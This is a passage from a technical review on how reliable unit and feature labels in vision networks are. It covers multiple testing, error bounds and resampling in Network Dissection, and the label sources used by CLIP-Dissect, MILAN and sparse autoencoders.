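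## How certain is a label drawn from a finite set of images?

Choosing a label and testing one both depend on which images happen to be in the set. Broden has an average of only 38 photographs per scene class, and as few as ten for some labels. Another set of photographs of the same kind would give every concept a slightly different score, and for some units a different concept would score highest.

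### Picking the best of 1,197 concepts

Bau and colleagues score each unit for 1,197 concepts and keep the highest-scoring concept. For the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, that makes about 306,000 scores. Each score depends partly on chance, and chance is likely to have raised the highest of many scores.

When no link exists, a significance test at the usual 5% level has a one in twenty chance of finding one. The chance of at least one false finding rises above 64% with 20 such independent tests and above 99% with 100 (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025).

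*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Some of the model's internal values correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive, though the paper suggests that these correlations would probably not remain significant after a correction.

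The same thing can happen to a unit. Suppose a unit is active on a random 5% of images, and each of Broden's 468 scene classes has ten images. The unit will be active on an average of 0.5 images per class, but in about five classes it will be active on three or more by chance. A researcher who looked only at the unit's best class, say lock chambers, would see it respond to at least 30% of the pictures in that class. On new pictures of lock chambers, it would respond to about 5%.

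Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector only if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so a unit that responds at random will rarely qualify. About 17,800 Broden images have a scene label, and a unit that is active on 0.5% of their area is active on the equivalent of 89 whole images. If those were 89 random images, they would have to include at least five of a class's 38 images for the IoU to exceed 0.04. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 468 classes is about 1 in 1,600.

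Luck matters more for units that do respond to something. Imagine a unit whose true IoU is 0.035 for each of 20 related concepts, and suppose the choice of images shifts each measured score by about 0.005 up or down. If these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured scores will be about 0.044 on average, enough for the unit to count as a detector. On new images, the winning concept's score would average 0.035, which is below the cut-off. Labels should therefore be scored on different images from those used to choose them. Network Dissection uses the same images for both, so the scores of the winning labels are too high on average, and so is the number of detectors among units close to the cut-off.

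### Correcting for the number of concepts

One remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing more concepts. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 1,197 concepts a p-value has to be below 0.00004 instead of 0.05. The p-values INVERT reports for its labels would need the same correction.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of single units in models for tabular data, computes two p-values for each pair of a unit and a concept. One measures how unusual the pair's score is among all units, and the other measures how unusual it is among all concepts. The study then takes the smaller p-value and adjusts it for the number of tests.

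The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one false finding. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. If a layer has 81 detectors at a false discovery rate of 5%, about four of them should be false on average. Limiting this rate may be more useful for a count, since a few false detectors hardly matter when comparing 81 with 40.

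Another approach compares a unit's best score with the best score that chance produces. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which labels units in models trained on protein sequences, replaces each concept's inputs with randomly chosen ones, computes the AUC for each fake concept, and records the highest value for each unit. This baseline is also a maximum over many concepts, so it is inflated in the same way as the real best score. One could do the same with Broden by assigning each concept's outlines to random images from the same category.

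Ranking units without such a test always selects some of them. In a simulation for *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), a layer has 32 units that detect short patterns in random DNA sequences. In one version, the outcome is pure noise that none of the patterns predict, but a rule that picks the 16 units with the largest scores still selects half the layer.

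### Labelling as learning in reverse

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng ask how far a measured score can be from the true score, meaning the score on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind.

They compare labelling a unit to training a network. In ordinary training, the human labels are fixed, and the computer searches many possible networks for one that fits them. When a researcher labels a unit, the unit is fixed, and the search is over concepts. The probe dataset serves as the training data, so a label can overfit the probe images just as a network can overfit its training images. The mathematics that machine learning uses to limit overfitting therefore also applies to labels.

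The first of the argument's two steps concerns a single concept. For a given risk $\delta$, say 5%, there is a margin $r(\delta)$ such that the measured score $\hat s$ differs from the true score $s$ by more than $r(\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$.

The second step extends this to the whole vocabulary $C$, which has $|C|$ concepts. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each concept gets only a share $\delta/|C|$ of the risk, the total risk is still at most $\delta$. So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

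$$\max_{c \in C} |\hat s(c) - s(c)| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The limit holds for every concept at once, so it applies to the winning label even if that label won partly by luck. The winner's true score can be at most $2r$ below that of the best concept in the vocabulary, because the winner's measured score may be too high by $r$ while the best concept's is too low by $r$.

The result requires a finite vocabulary and images drawn independently from one distribution.

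### How fast each score settles

For the scores that Yan and colleagues analyse, the margin for one concept has the same form:

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The scores differ only in $m$, the number of images that effectively count. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, so every image counts. IoU counts only images on which the unit is active or the concept is present. For AUC, $m$ is $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept.

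The table applies these formulas to 10,000 images, a unit that is active on 5% of them, and a risk of 5%. The two concepts come from the group's own simulation. One appears in 5% of images and overlaps well with the unit, and the other appears in 0.1%. "Recall" and "precision" have the same meanings here as in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*; Yan and colleagues swap the two names.

| Score | Images that count, common concept | Margin | Images that count, rare concept | Margin |
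|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| IoU | 700 | 0.05 | 501 | 0.06 |
| Recall | 500 | 0.06 | 500 | 0.06 |
| Precision | 500 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.43 |
| AUC | 475 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.43 |

To check the theory, they drew 1,000 random datasets for each concept and recorded the error that 95% of the datasets stayed below. Accuracy converged fastest for both concepts. For the rare concept, AUC and precision had much larger errors than IoU and recall, as the formulas predict. For the common concept, AUC had smaller errors than IoU, recall and precision, which the formulas don't predict. The formulas give only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can be well below it.

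A score can settle quickly and still be a poor one. Accuracy, which failed both sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, settles quickly because it counts images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Even a concept that appears in no image has 95% accuracy for this unit. IoU ignores images with neither activation nor concept, so it needs a larger dataset to reach the same margin.

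Yan and colleagues also simulated choosing a label from 1,000 concepts, each appearing in between 0.01% and 10% of images. They picked the concept with the highest measured score and compared its true score with the best true score. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many images. Most scores that use unthresholded activations, including correlation, showed a similar rate on both artificial data and ImageNet photographs.

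### The number of images IoU needs

The formula for IoU needs one correction. In the paper's table of rates, the quantity $m$ in the denominator is a sum of shares of the dataset, which can't exceed 1. At a risk of 5%, the margin would then be at least 1.36 regardless of the number of images, which is meaningless for a score between 0 and 1. The derivation in the appendix shows that $m$ has to be a number of images, because it treats IoU as accuracy measured only on the images in the relevant group. The size of that group therefore replaces the size of the dataset.

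With this reading, one can work out how many images are needed for a margin $r$ over a whole vocabulary:

$$m = \frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2r^2}$$

For Broden's 1,197 concepts and a risk of 5%, the logarithm is 10.8. A margin of 0.04 therefore requires about 3,400 images on which the unit is active or the concept is present, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 13,500. The table shows how these numbers depend on the vocabulary. The last row covers formulas that join three Broden concepts with "and", "or" or "and not".

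| Vocabulary | Images for a margin of 0.04 | Images for a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 concepts, as in the X-ray study | 2,100 | 8,500 |
| 1,197 concepts (Broden) | 3,400 | 13,500 |
| 20,000 English words | 4,200 | 17,000 |
| about 15 billion formulas | 8,500 | 33,900 |

The number of images needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. Going from 1,197 words to 15 billion formulas multiplies the number of images by 2.5, while halving the margin multiplies it by four.

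A margin of 0.04 is also not very informative for Network Dissection because it is as large as the cut-off. A unit with a measured IoU of 0.04 could have a true IoU anywhere from 0 to 0.08.

Broden's scene classes fall far short of these numbers. The average class adds at most 38 images to those that count, so the unit would have to be active on nearly all of the 3,400. If a unit is active somewhere in 890 images, or 5% of the 17,800 scene images, adding the 38 from the class gives a margin of 0.076, almost twice the cut-off. For a perfect scene detector, active on exactly the 38 images of one class, the formula gives a margin of 0.38.

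These margins are worst-case figures, and the real errors are probably much smaller. The formula has to hold for any true score, including 0.5, where chance variation is greatest, and scores near 0.04 vary much less. For a true IoU of 0.04 and the same 1,197 concepts, a rough calculation with the normal distribution gives about 400 images for a margin of 0.04. A margin of 0.01 is more useful, because the average IoU in the networks that La Rosa and colleagues tested was within 0.01 of the cut-off. That margin needs about 6,500 images by the rough calculation and about 54,000 by the formula.

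The formula also doesn't quite fit Network Dissection, because it treats each image as one sample, on which a unit is either active or not, whereas Network Dissection adds up pixels over all images. A photograph of a large lamp may contain 10,000 lamp pixels, but they all show the same lamp, so they are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate photographs. Counting pixels as samples would make the scores look far more certain than they are. Broden also isn't a random sample from one distribution, since its builders merged five collections and kept only labels with at least ten images.

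The guarantee covers one unit at a time. Extending it to all 256 units in a layer means also dividing the risk by 256, which raises the number of images needed for a margin of 0.04 from 3,400 to about 5,100 per unit.

### Testing labels on separate images

Testing the chosen label on separate images requires no allowance for the size of the vocabulary, because only one label is tested. For a margin of 0.04, the formula then requires about 1,150 test images instead of 3,400. Choosing the highest-scoring label also doesn't inflate the test score, because the test images weren't used to choose the label.

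Testing labels on separate images leaves fewer images for choosing them. Splitting Broden in half would leave the average scene class with 19 images for choosing labels and 19 for testing them, and the smallest classes with five for each. Choosing labels on each half, testing them on the other, and averaging the results could reduce the loss, but the two halves may give a unit different labels.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, collected new images instead. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, then used 1,370 photographs from ADE20k to label the 64 units of a layer near its output by three methods. The first method searches about two million Wikipedia categories for the one that best separates the photographs that strongly activate a unit from those that barely do. The second is CLIP-Dissect. The third gives the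 language model GPT-4 lists of the objects in both groups of photographs.

They then downloaded up to 200 Google Images results for each label. They used 80% of the pictures to check the label, and confirmed it if at least 80% of those activated the unit. They used the remaining 20% to test whether the unit responded more strongly to these pictures than to pictures found for the other labels.

| Method | Labels confirmed, out of 64 units | Also significant at the 5% level |
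|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia categories | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |

For every method, more than half of the labels failed on new images, although each had been the method's best choice for its unit on the original photographs. Counting labelled units on the original photographs alone would have given 64.

Some of the failures come from the web pictures differing in kind from ADE20k's photographs, and not from labels that won by chance. Unit 1, labelled "crosswalk", was active on 89% of the crosswalk pictures in the first check, and most of the example pictures that failed to activate it were computer-generated. The confirmation rule also ignores how often a unit is active on other pictures, so it would confirm any label for a unit that is active on nearly everything. The significance test partly makes up for this. Unit 0 passed the first check as a "building" unit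 but responded about as strongly to other pictures.

### Resampling the images

When no new images are available, one can estimate how much a label depends on the particular sample by drawing new samples from the old one. This is the bootstrap, a standard technique in statistics. Yan and colleagues apply it to any labelling method as follows:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset until the new set is as large as the original. An image can be drawn more than once, and on average about 37% of the images are left out.
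2. Run the labelling method on the new set and record the unit's label.
3. Repeat this many times (they use 100) and count how often each label wins.
4. Put the most frequent label into a candidate set, then the next most frequent, and so on until the labels in the set account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The result is a short list of labels with their frequencies, instead of a single label. A unit labelled "dog" in 97 runs has a candidate set of one. A unit labelled "bed" in 50 runs, "curtain" in 30 and "pillow" in 15 has a candidate set of three, and a researcher would know not to rely heavily on "bed".

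Concepts with few images vary most between runs. A concept with 10 images will appear about 10 times in a resampled set, but 7 or 13 times would be normal, and some of those will be repeats of the same image.

The group compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect on three networks. The table shows how often the most frequent label was chosen and how many labels, on average, were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

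| Network | Network Dissection: top label's share | Labels for 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: top label's share | Labels for 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was the more stable method on ResNet50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The group suggests this is because it uses the position of a concept in the image. But on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, a unit's most frequent label under Network Dissection came up in only 28% of the runs, and it took about seven labels per unit to cover 90% of the runs. A unit's published label in such a layer is close to an arbitrary pick from several candidates, even though the photographs all come from the same dataset.

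So comparing counts between these networks would mean comparing fairly stable labels with very unstable ones. Yan and colleagues report how stable the labels are, but not how stable the counts are. The number of detectors may vary less, because a unit can pass the cut-off under several different labels.

The method adds little computing time, because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect with Broden's vocabulary, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 resampled runs took another 65. But with a vocabulary of 20,000 English words, the resampled runs took 349 seconds, longer than computing the activations.

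### How strong the guarantee is

Yan and colleagues also derive a guaranteed probability that the candidate set contains the right label. They assume that the right concept is in the vocabulary and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some gap.

The idea behind the proof is that if the labels in a candidate set account for 95 of 100 runs, the right label can be missing from the set only if it won at most five. That would be extremely unlikely if the runs are independent and each is more likely than not to find the right label.

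The earlier bound gives the chance that a single run succeeds, with the margin set to half the gap between the right concept and its closest rival. For a gap of 0.04 and a 5% risk of error, it requires 13,500 images, as before. Many real gaps are much smaller. On ADE20k, unit 383 in the network that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied scores 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain". To guarantee the right choice across that gap of 0.005, the formula requires about 860,000 images that count, but the study had only 19,733 photographs from ADE20k. The formula is pessimistic, but not by enough to make 19,733 photographs sufficient.

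The published guarantee has two further problems. First, the runs aren't independent, because every resampled set comes from the same original images. If those images happen to include unusual pictures of beds, most of the 100 runs will include them too, and the runs can all agree on the wrong label. Second, the formula seems to contain a mistake. The guaranteed probability falls as the candidate set grows, although adding labels can't make a set less likely to contain the right one, and the theorem and its proof swap the probabilities of error and success. The candidate sets still usefully describe how much a label varies, but the formula's coverage probabilities aren't reliable enough to quote.

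### What resampling one dataset misses

Resampling measures only the error that comes from having a limited number of images of one kind. It can't measure how the unit would respond to images of another kind, or how it would be labelled using words that the dataset lacks.

Bykov and colleagues labelled the units of a ResNet18 with the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, and unit 154 received the label "African chameleon". Earlier work had found that networks trained on ImageNet depend on Chinese watermarks, so they added two new labels and 100 images with random text laid over them, 50 in Chinese and 50 in Latin script. Unit 154's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Resampling the original 50,000 photographs could never have produced that label, because none of them had it. The first assumption of the guarantee, that the right concept is in the vocabulary, did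 not hold, so the candidate set would have been wrong however often "African chameleon" won. Resampling ADE20k would have missed the label changes on Pascal in the same way.

Slightly altering the same images can also change the labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, found that slight random noise in the probe images changed the labels of up to 28% of units in deeper layers with a captioning method called MILAN, but only about 6% with Network Dissection.

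*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. One is sampling error, together with missing corrections for multiple tests, which standard statistics can deal with. Another is that even the best available explanation fits badly, as for a unit whose concept has no word in Broden. A third is that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when two concepts have the same true IoU. More images of the same kind fix neither of these last two problems. The fourth is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim, such as measuring a unit's overlap with "stove" and claiming that the network uses the unit to recognise stoves.

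## Do labels produced by a model remove the dependence?

A second network can supply the concept labels that most image collections lack, so researchers can probe a network with any photographs they like, including its own validation images. They still have to choose the concept words, the activation threshold and the matching score, and the labelling model adds errors.

Three methods use a model to produce labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) keeps Network Dissection's overlap score but takes the outlines from a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to every pixel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses no outlines and compares each unit's activity with the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues,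 2022) introduces MILAN, which writes a short phrase about the image regions that activate a unit most strongly.

| | Network Dissection, 2017 | 2020 version | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | annotators | segmentation network | CLIP | captioning model trained on human descriptions |
| Possible labels | 1,197 concepts | 1,825 concepts | 20,000 common English words | any short phrase |
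| Responses that count | top 0.5% of positions | top 1% of positions | top 100 images | top 1% of positions, in the top 15 images |
| Rule for a detector | IoU above 0.04 | IoU above 0.04 | score above 0.16 | none |

### Outlines from a segmentation network

Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They scored its units on the dataset's 36,500 validation photographs, 100 per scene category, which were not used in training. The 2017 method could not have used these photographs, because they have scene labels but no outlines of the concepts in them.

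The outlines came from Xiao and colleagues' network for Unified Perceptual Parsing, trained here on ADE20K. A fixed rule turned pixel values into colour names. The resulting vocabulary has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no scenes or textures, which together had 515 classes in Broden.

The group made most of the parts by splitting the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and giving each half its own label. If all 335 objects had four halves, these account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. Three units that would all have been labelled "airplane" in 2017 could now be labelled "airplane", "top of airplane" and "left of airplane", and so count as three unique detectors instead of one.

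In the last convolutional layer, units matched 93 different concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). Two layers earlier, units matched 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The larger active share probably helped units match colours, since doubling it raises the highest possible IoU for an average colour from 0.055 to 0.11. We can't compare the 93 with a count from 2017, because the images, the words, the source of the outlines and the active share all changed.

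The segmentation network makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU with human outlines is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that was active on exactly the right pixels would therefore score only about 0.23 against the network's labels for an average object. These figures must come from photographs with human outlines, so they don't show how well the network does on Places365.

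Such errors can lower or raise a unit's score. Suppose a concept covers 10,000 of a million pixels, and a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, 1,000 of which show the concept. With perfect outlines, its IoU is 0.053, so it passes. Now suppose the segmentation network finds only half of the concept's pixels and mislabels 5,000 others.

- If the mistakes have nothing to do with the unit, the overlap falls to about 545 pixels and the IoU to 0.028, so the unit fails.
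- If the unit is active on half of the mislabelled pixels, the overlap rises to 3,000 and the IoU to 0.18.

The second case could arise if both networks misclassify the same windows as paintings. This is plausible because both were trained on photographs of scenes. A high score can therefore result from an error that both networks make.

One way to guard against this is to check a label against human labels from another source. Bau and colleagues did this for unit 150, which had an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". They tested whether the unit's peak activation could separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest. It reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This supports the label, but the test covers only one unit and a common, distinctive object.

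### Outlines for any word

A segmentation network of this kind can label only the concepts in its training data. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method removes this limit by using a model, CAT-Seg in their main experiments, that can outline things it was never trained to outline. The user supplies lists of words, and the model assigns each pixel the most likely word from each list.

In the open-vocabulary method, the words in the list therefore affect one another's labels. If the list has "sofa" but not "ottoman", the model may well label ottomans as sofas, and adding "ottoman" takes those pixels away from "sofa". A unit's IoU for "sofa" can then change while the network, the photographs and the word "sofa" stay the same. In Broden, adding "ottoman" to the vocabulary would leave the outlines of sofas unchanged.

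La Rosa and Gilpin also let the user add or remove words after seeing the first explanations. This helps when a list lacks an obvious concept, but each round gives every unit another chance to get a high-scoring label. A count made after several rounds will be too high unless someone tests the final labels on new photographs.

### CLIP-Dissect and the word list

Oikarinen and Weng's method needs no outlines:

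1. CLIP computes how similar each probe image is to each word on the list.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method averages each unit's activation map to get one value per image.
3. A similarity function compares the unit's values with CLIP's values for every word, and the unit gets the best-matching word.

The similarity function takes the images that activate unit $k$ most strongly, $B_k$, and scores each word $t$ by

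$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The first term is high if CLIP gives the word a high probability on all of these images. The second term lowers the score of words that fit many units in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The preferred version, SoftWPMI, uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to each image further down the ranking.

Both terms depend on things outside the unit. CLIP's probabilities for an image add up to 1 over the whole list of words, so adding a word lowers the probabilities of the others. If "dog" has a probability of 0.8 and someone adds "puppy", which fits the image equally well, "dog" and "puppy" each get 0.44. The second term is an average over the layer, so a unit's label can change when researchers label it together with different units.

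Oikarinen and Weng varied the probe images, the word list and the similarity function. They tested the method on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, whose correct labels are the class names. The middle column of the table shows how close the chosen words were in meaning to the class names, measured with a language model (1 is identical). The last column shows how often the method chose the exact class name when the word list was the class names.

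| Probe images | Similarity, with 20,000 words | Exact name, with 1,000 class names |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.37 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 0.39 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 0.53 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 0.52 | 95.4% |

Changing the probe images from ImageNet to Broden lowered the share of exact names from 95.0% to 70.5%, with the same network, words and score. This supports the advice to match the probe images to the training images, which is much easier when a model produces the labels.

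The word list affected the similarity even more. With ImageNet photographs, the similarity was 0.42 for Broden's vocabulary and for a list of 3,000 words, 0.47 for 10,000 words, 0.53 for 20,000 words and 0.97 for the class names. The last figure is so high because the list contains every right answer, which researchers can't arrange for hidden units.

The similarity function mattered most. Cosine similarity found the exact name for 15.9% of the units on the ImageNet photographs, compared with 95.0% for SoftWPMI. Yet cosine similarity came second in the 2025 tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, so a similarity function that works with one source of labels may fail with another. Cosine similarity may have done badly here because it is sensitive to an added constant, and CLIP gives even unrelated words a similarity well above zero.

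CLIP-Dissect can also find a concept that no probe image shows. With CIFAR-100, which has no photographs of dogs or birds, it named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It recognised two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. IoU scoring cannot do this, because a concept that is missing from the images has an IoU of 0. CLIP-Dissect therefore depends less on which concepts appear in the probe images, although it got most of the dog and bird units wrong.

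The method averages each activation map, which discards the location of the response. Among early units in a ResNet-152, it labelled one "zebra" that probably detects stripes and another "underwater" that probably detects blue. Stripes and zebras appear in the same photographs, and the calculation does not separate them. The method also missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

### How CLIP-Dissect counts interpretable units

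Oikarinen and Weng report that 69.7% of the units in a ResNet18 trained on Places365 are interpretable, and 77.8% of those in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Both percentages depend on a cut-off they derived from human ratings.

Two evaluators looked at the ten most activating images for each of 500 units, 50 from each of five layers in both networks. They rated the label 1 if it described most of the images, 0.5 if it described about half of them or was slightly off, and 0 otherwise. The ratings averaged 0.655. The group then set the cut-off on the similarity score at 0.16, the lowest value at which the passing units averaged at least 0.75. The units below the cut-off averaged 0.53.

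The count therefore depends on the target of 0.75 and on the mix of layers. With a target of 0.65, every unit would count as interpretable, because the average over all units is above 0.65. The published averages imply that about 58% of the rated units passed, a smaller share than in either network. This may be because the rated sample has equal numbers of units from each layer, whereas the late layers have far more units than the early ones.

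The evaluators gave the same rating for 68.4% of the units and opposite ratings (1 and 0) for only 2.4%. In a larger test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. Labels drawn at random from the word list scored 2.61, so part of the rating depends little on whether the label is right. The raters also saw only the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. When the researchers sampled images from the top 1% and 5% of activations, many showed concepts only loosely related to the label.

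*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* ran a resampling test in which CLIP-Dissect's labels often changed from run to run. Labelling a layer takes minutes, so researchers could easily report how a count changes with the word list and the images.

### Phrases written by MILAN

MILAN has no word list at all. Hernandez and colleagues showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for one sentence about what the regions show. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, which gave 60,000 descriptions. The group trained a captioning model on these, and a language model on their text alone. The label is the phrase $d$ that maximises

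$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of highlighted regions. The captioning model supplies the first term. The second, from the language model, penalises phrases that people would write about almost any unit, and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

Some of the labels are far more specific than Broden's words. One unit in a scene network responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, and others get phrases such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". But the vocabulary now depends on the training data. MILAN's phrases averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. For things its training data didn't cover, the captioning model wrote "noodle dishes" for a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, and "similar color patterns" for a sea life unit.

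The labels also depend on which networks supplied the training examples. Oikarinen and Weng compared a MILAN model trained on units from both ImageNet and Places365 networks with one trained only on Places365 units. The model trained only on Places365 units did poorly on ImageNet concepts such as spiders. *CoSy* lists MILAN's need for annotated training examples as a limit on using it for other tasks.

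*DeViL* (2023) evaluates a captioning method against the same human descriptions. The method's average agreement with people was 0.382 on BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning, compared with 0.381 for an ordinary captioning model called ClipCap and 0.362 for MILAN. Three different designs scored similarly, which suggests that the shared training descriptions matter more than the design.

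MILAN writes a phrase for every unit, so it has no detectors in Network Dissection's sense, and any count requires a further rule. To count face units, Hernandez and colleagues searched the phrases for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". They found 213 face units across 12 models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 142 across 12 models trained on a version with blurred faces. Both counts depend on those five words and on the probe images, which showed unblurred faces. If the probe images had been blurred too, some of the 142 units might have received other phrases.

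Counting unique detectors would be even harder, because someone would have to decide whether "noses" and "dog noses" are one concept or two, much as Bau and colleagues did in 2017 when they merged synonyms.

### How closely model-made labels match human ones

Agreement between people limits what one can expect from a model. The table shows average BERTScores for units in four networks. The first column compares the three annotators with one another, and the others compare each method with the annotators.

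| Network | Between annotators | MILAN | Network Dissection | Compositional Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

MILAN's labels match the annotators' labels more closely than the annotators' labels match one another, perhaps because its short, common phrases are close to an average description. This doesn't make them more accurate than a person's. The last two columns also differ in label source, since Network Dissection used several segmentation models with a large vocabulary, while the logical formulas used ADE20K's fixed annotations. Hernandez and colleagues think this partly explains why single words did better than formulas.

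*GAN Dissection* (2018) compares people's labels with those of a segmentation method more directly, using a network that generates pictures of living rooms. Five to nine people described what each of 512 units in one layer responds to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation method gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of those labels matched the word people used. Most of the other labels were slightly more specific or more general, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". Raters also judged the 154 labels, and for 149 of them, most raters accepted the label.

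The model's label matched the people's label for about two thirds of the units that both could label, but a count based on the model would miss 47 of the 201 units. Changing a label from "sofa" to "ottoman" hardly matters to a reader, but it can change the number of unique detectors. If the raters saw only images that activate the unit, as in most such tests, they could not detect labels that were too broad.

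La Rosa and Gilpin compared human outlines of the ADE20K validation images with outlines of the same images made by two models, Mask2Former and CAT-Seg. Mask2Former can outline only the concepts in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CAT-Seg works from a word list, and they gave it ADE20K's labels. The table shows the IoU of each unit's best formula, averaged over the 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, in each of the five activation ranges.

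| Activation range | Human outlines | Mask2Former | CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

CAT-Seg's figure for range 3 is probably a copying error, since all three of its published scores for that range are identical to those for range 2. The other averages are close, so an IoU cut-off would probably pass similar numbers of units with any of the three, but individual units could still get different labels. La Rosa and Gilpin find differences between the explanations, and analyse them in terms of misaligned outlines and different levels of detail.

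Oikarinen and Weng kept Broden's images and vocabulary but replaced the annotators' labels with CLIP's. They tested the 267 output units of a Places365-trained ResNet18 whose class names appear in Broden. Network Dissection, which uses the human labels, gave the exact class name for 43.8% of these units, and their method, CLIP-Dissect, did so for 58.1%. CLIP-Dissect also uses a different matching score, so we can't attribute the gain to the labels alone.

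These results suggest that labels produced by a model work about as well as human ones for common objects and scenes. They don't show this for rare concepts or specialist images. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP may not work for networks that need highly specific knowledge, such as those that classify astronomical images.

### Counting features from sparse autoencoders

More recent work often labels features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of a network's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express the activations of a larger one as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers use it because a single unit often responds to several concepts, and they hope each feature will represent only one.

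In vision, the larger network is often a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains its autoencoders on such patch activations. If $e$ is the list for one patch, then

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad e \approx W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

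The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The list $z$ is longer than $e$ but has few non-zero entries. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and one can label it the same way as a convolutional unit.

Researchers choose the length of $z$, so they decide how many features can be counted. If 5,000 features pass a test, they make up half of a list of 10,000 but a tenth of a list of 50,000. Researchers also use the images twice, first to train the autoencoder and then to label its features. A count of interpretable features therefore reflects the network less directly than a count of the network's own units does.

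Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic test from language models to label and score such features:

1. A captioning model describes every square of a grid laid over each photograph.
2. For each selected feature, the method finds the ten images with the highest average activation. A language model sees the captions and activations for five of them and guesses the concept.
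3. A language model then gets this guess, together with the captions of the other five images and five random ones, and predicts the feature's activation on every patch.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

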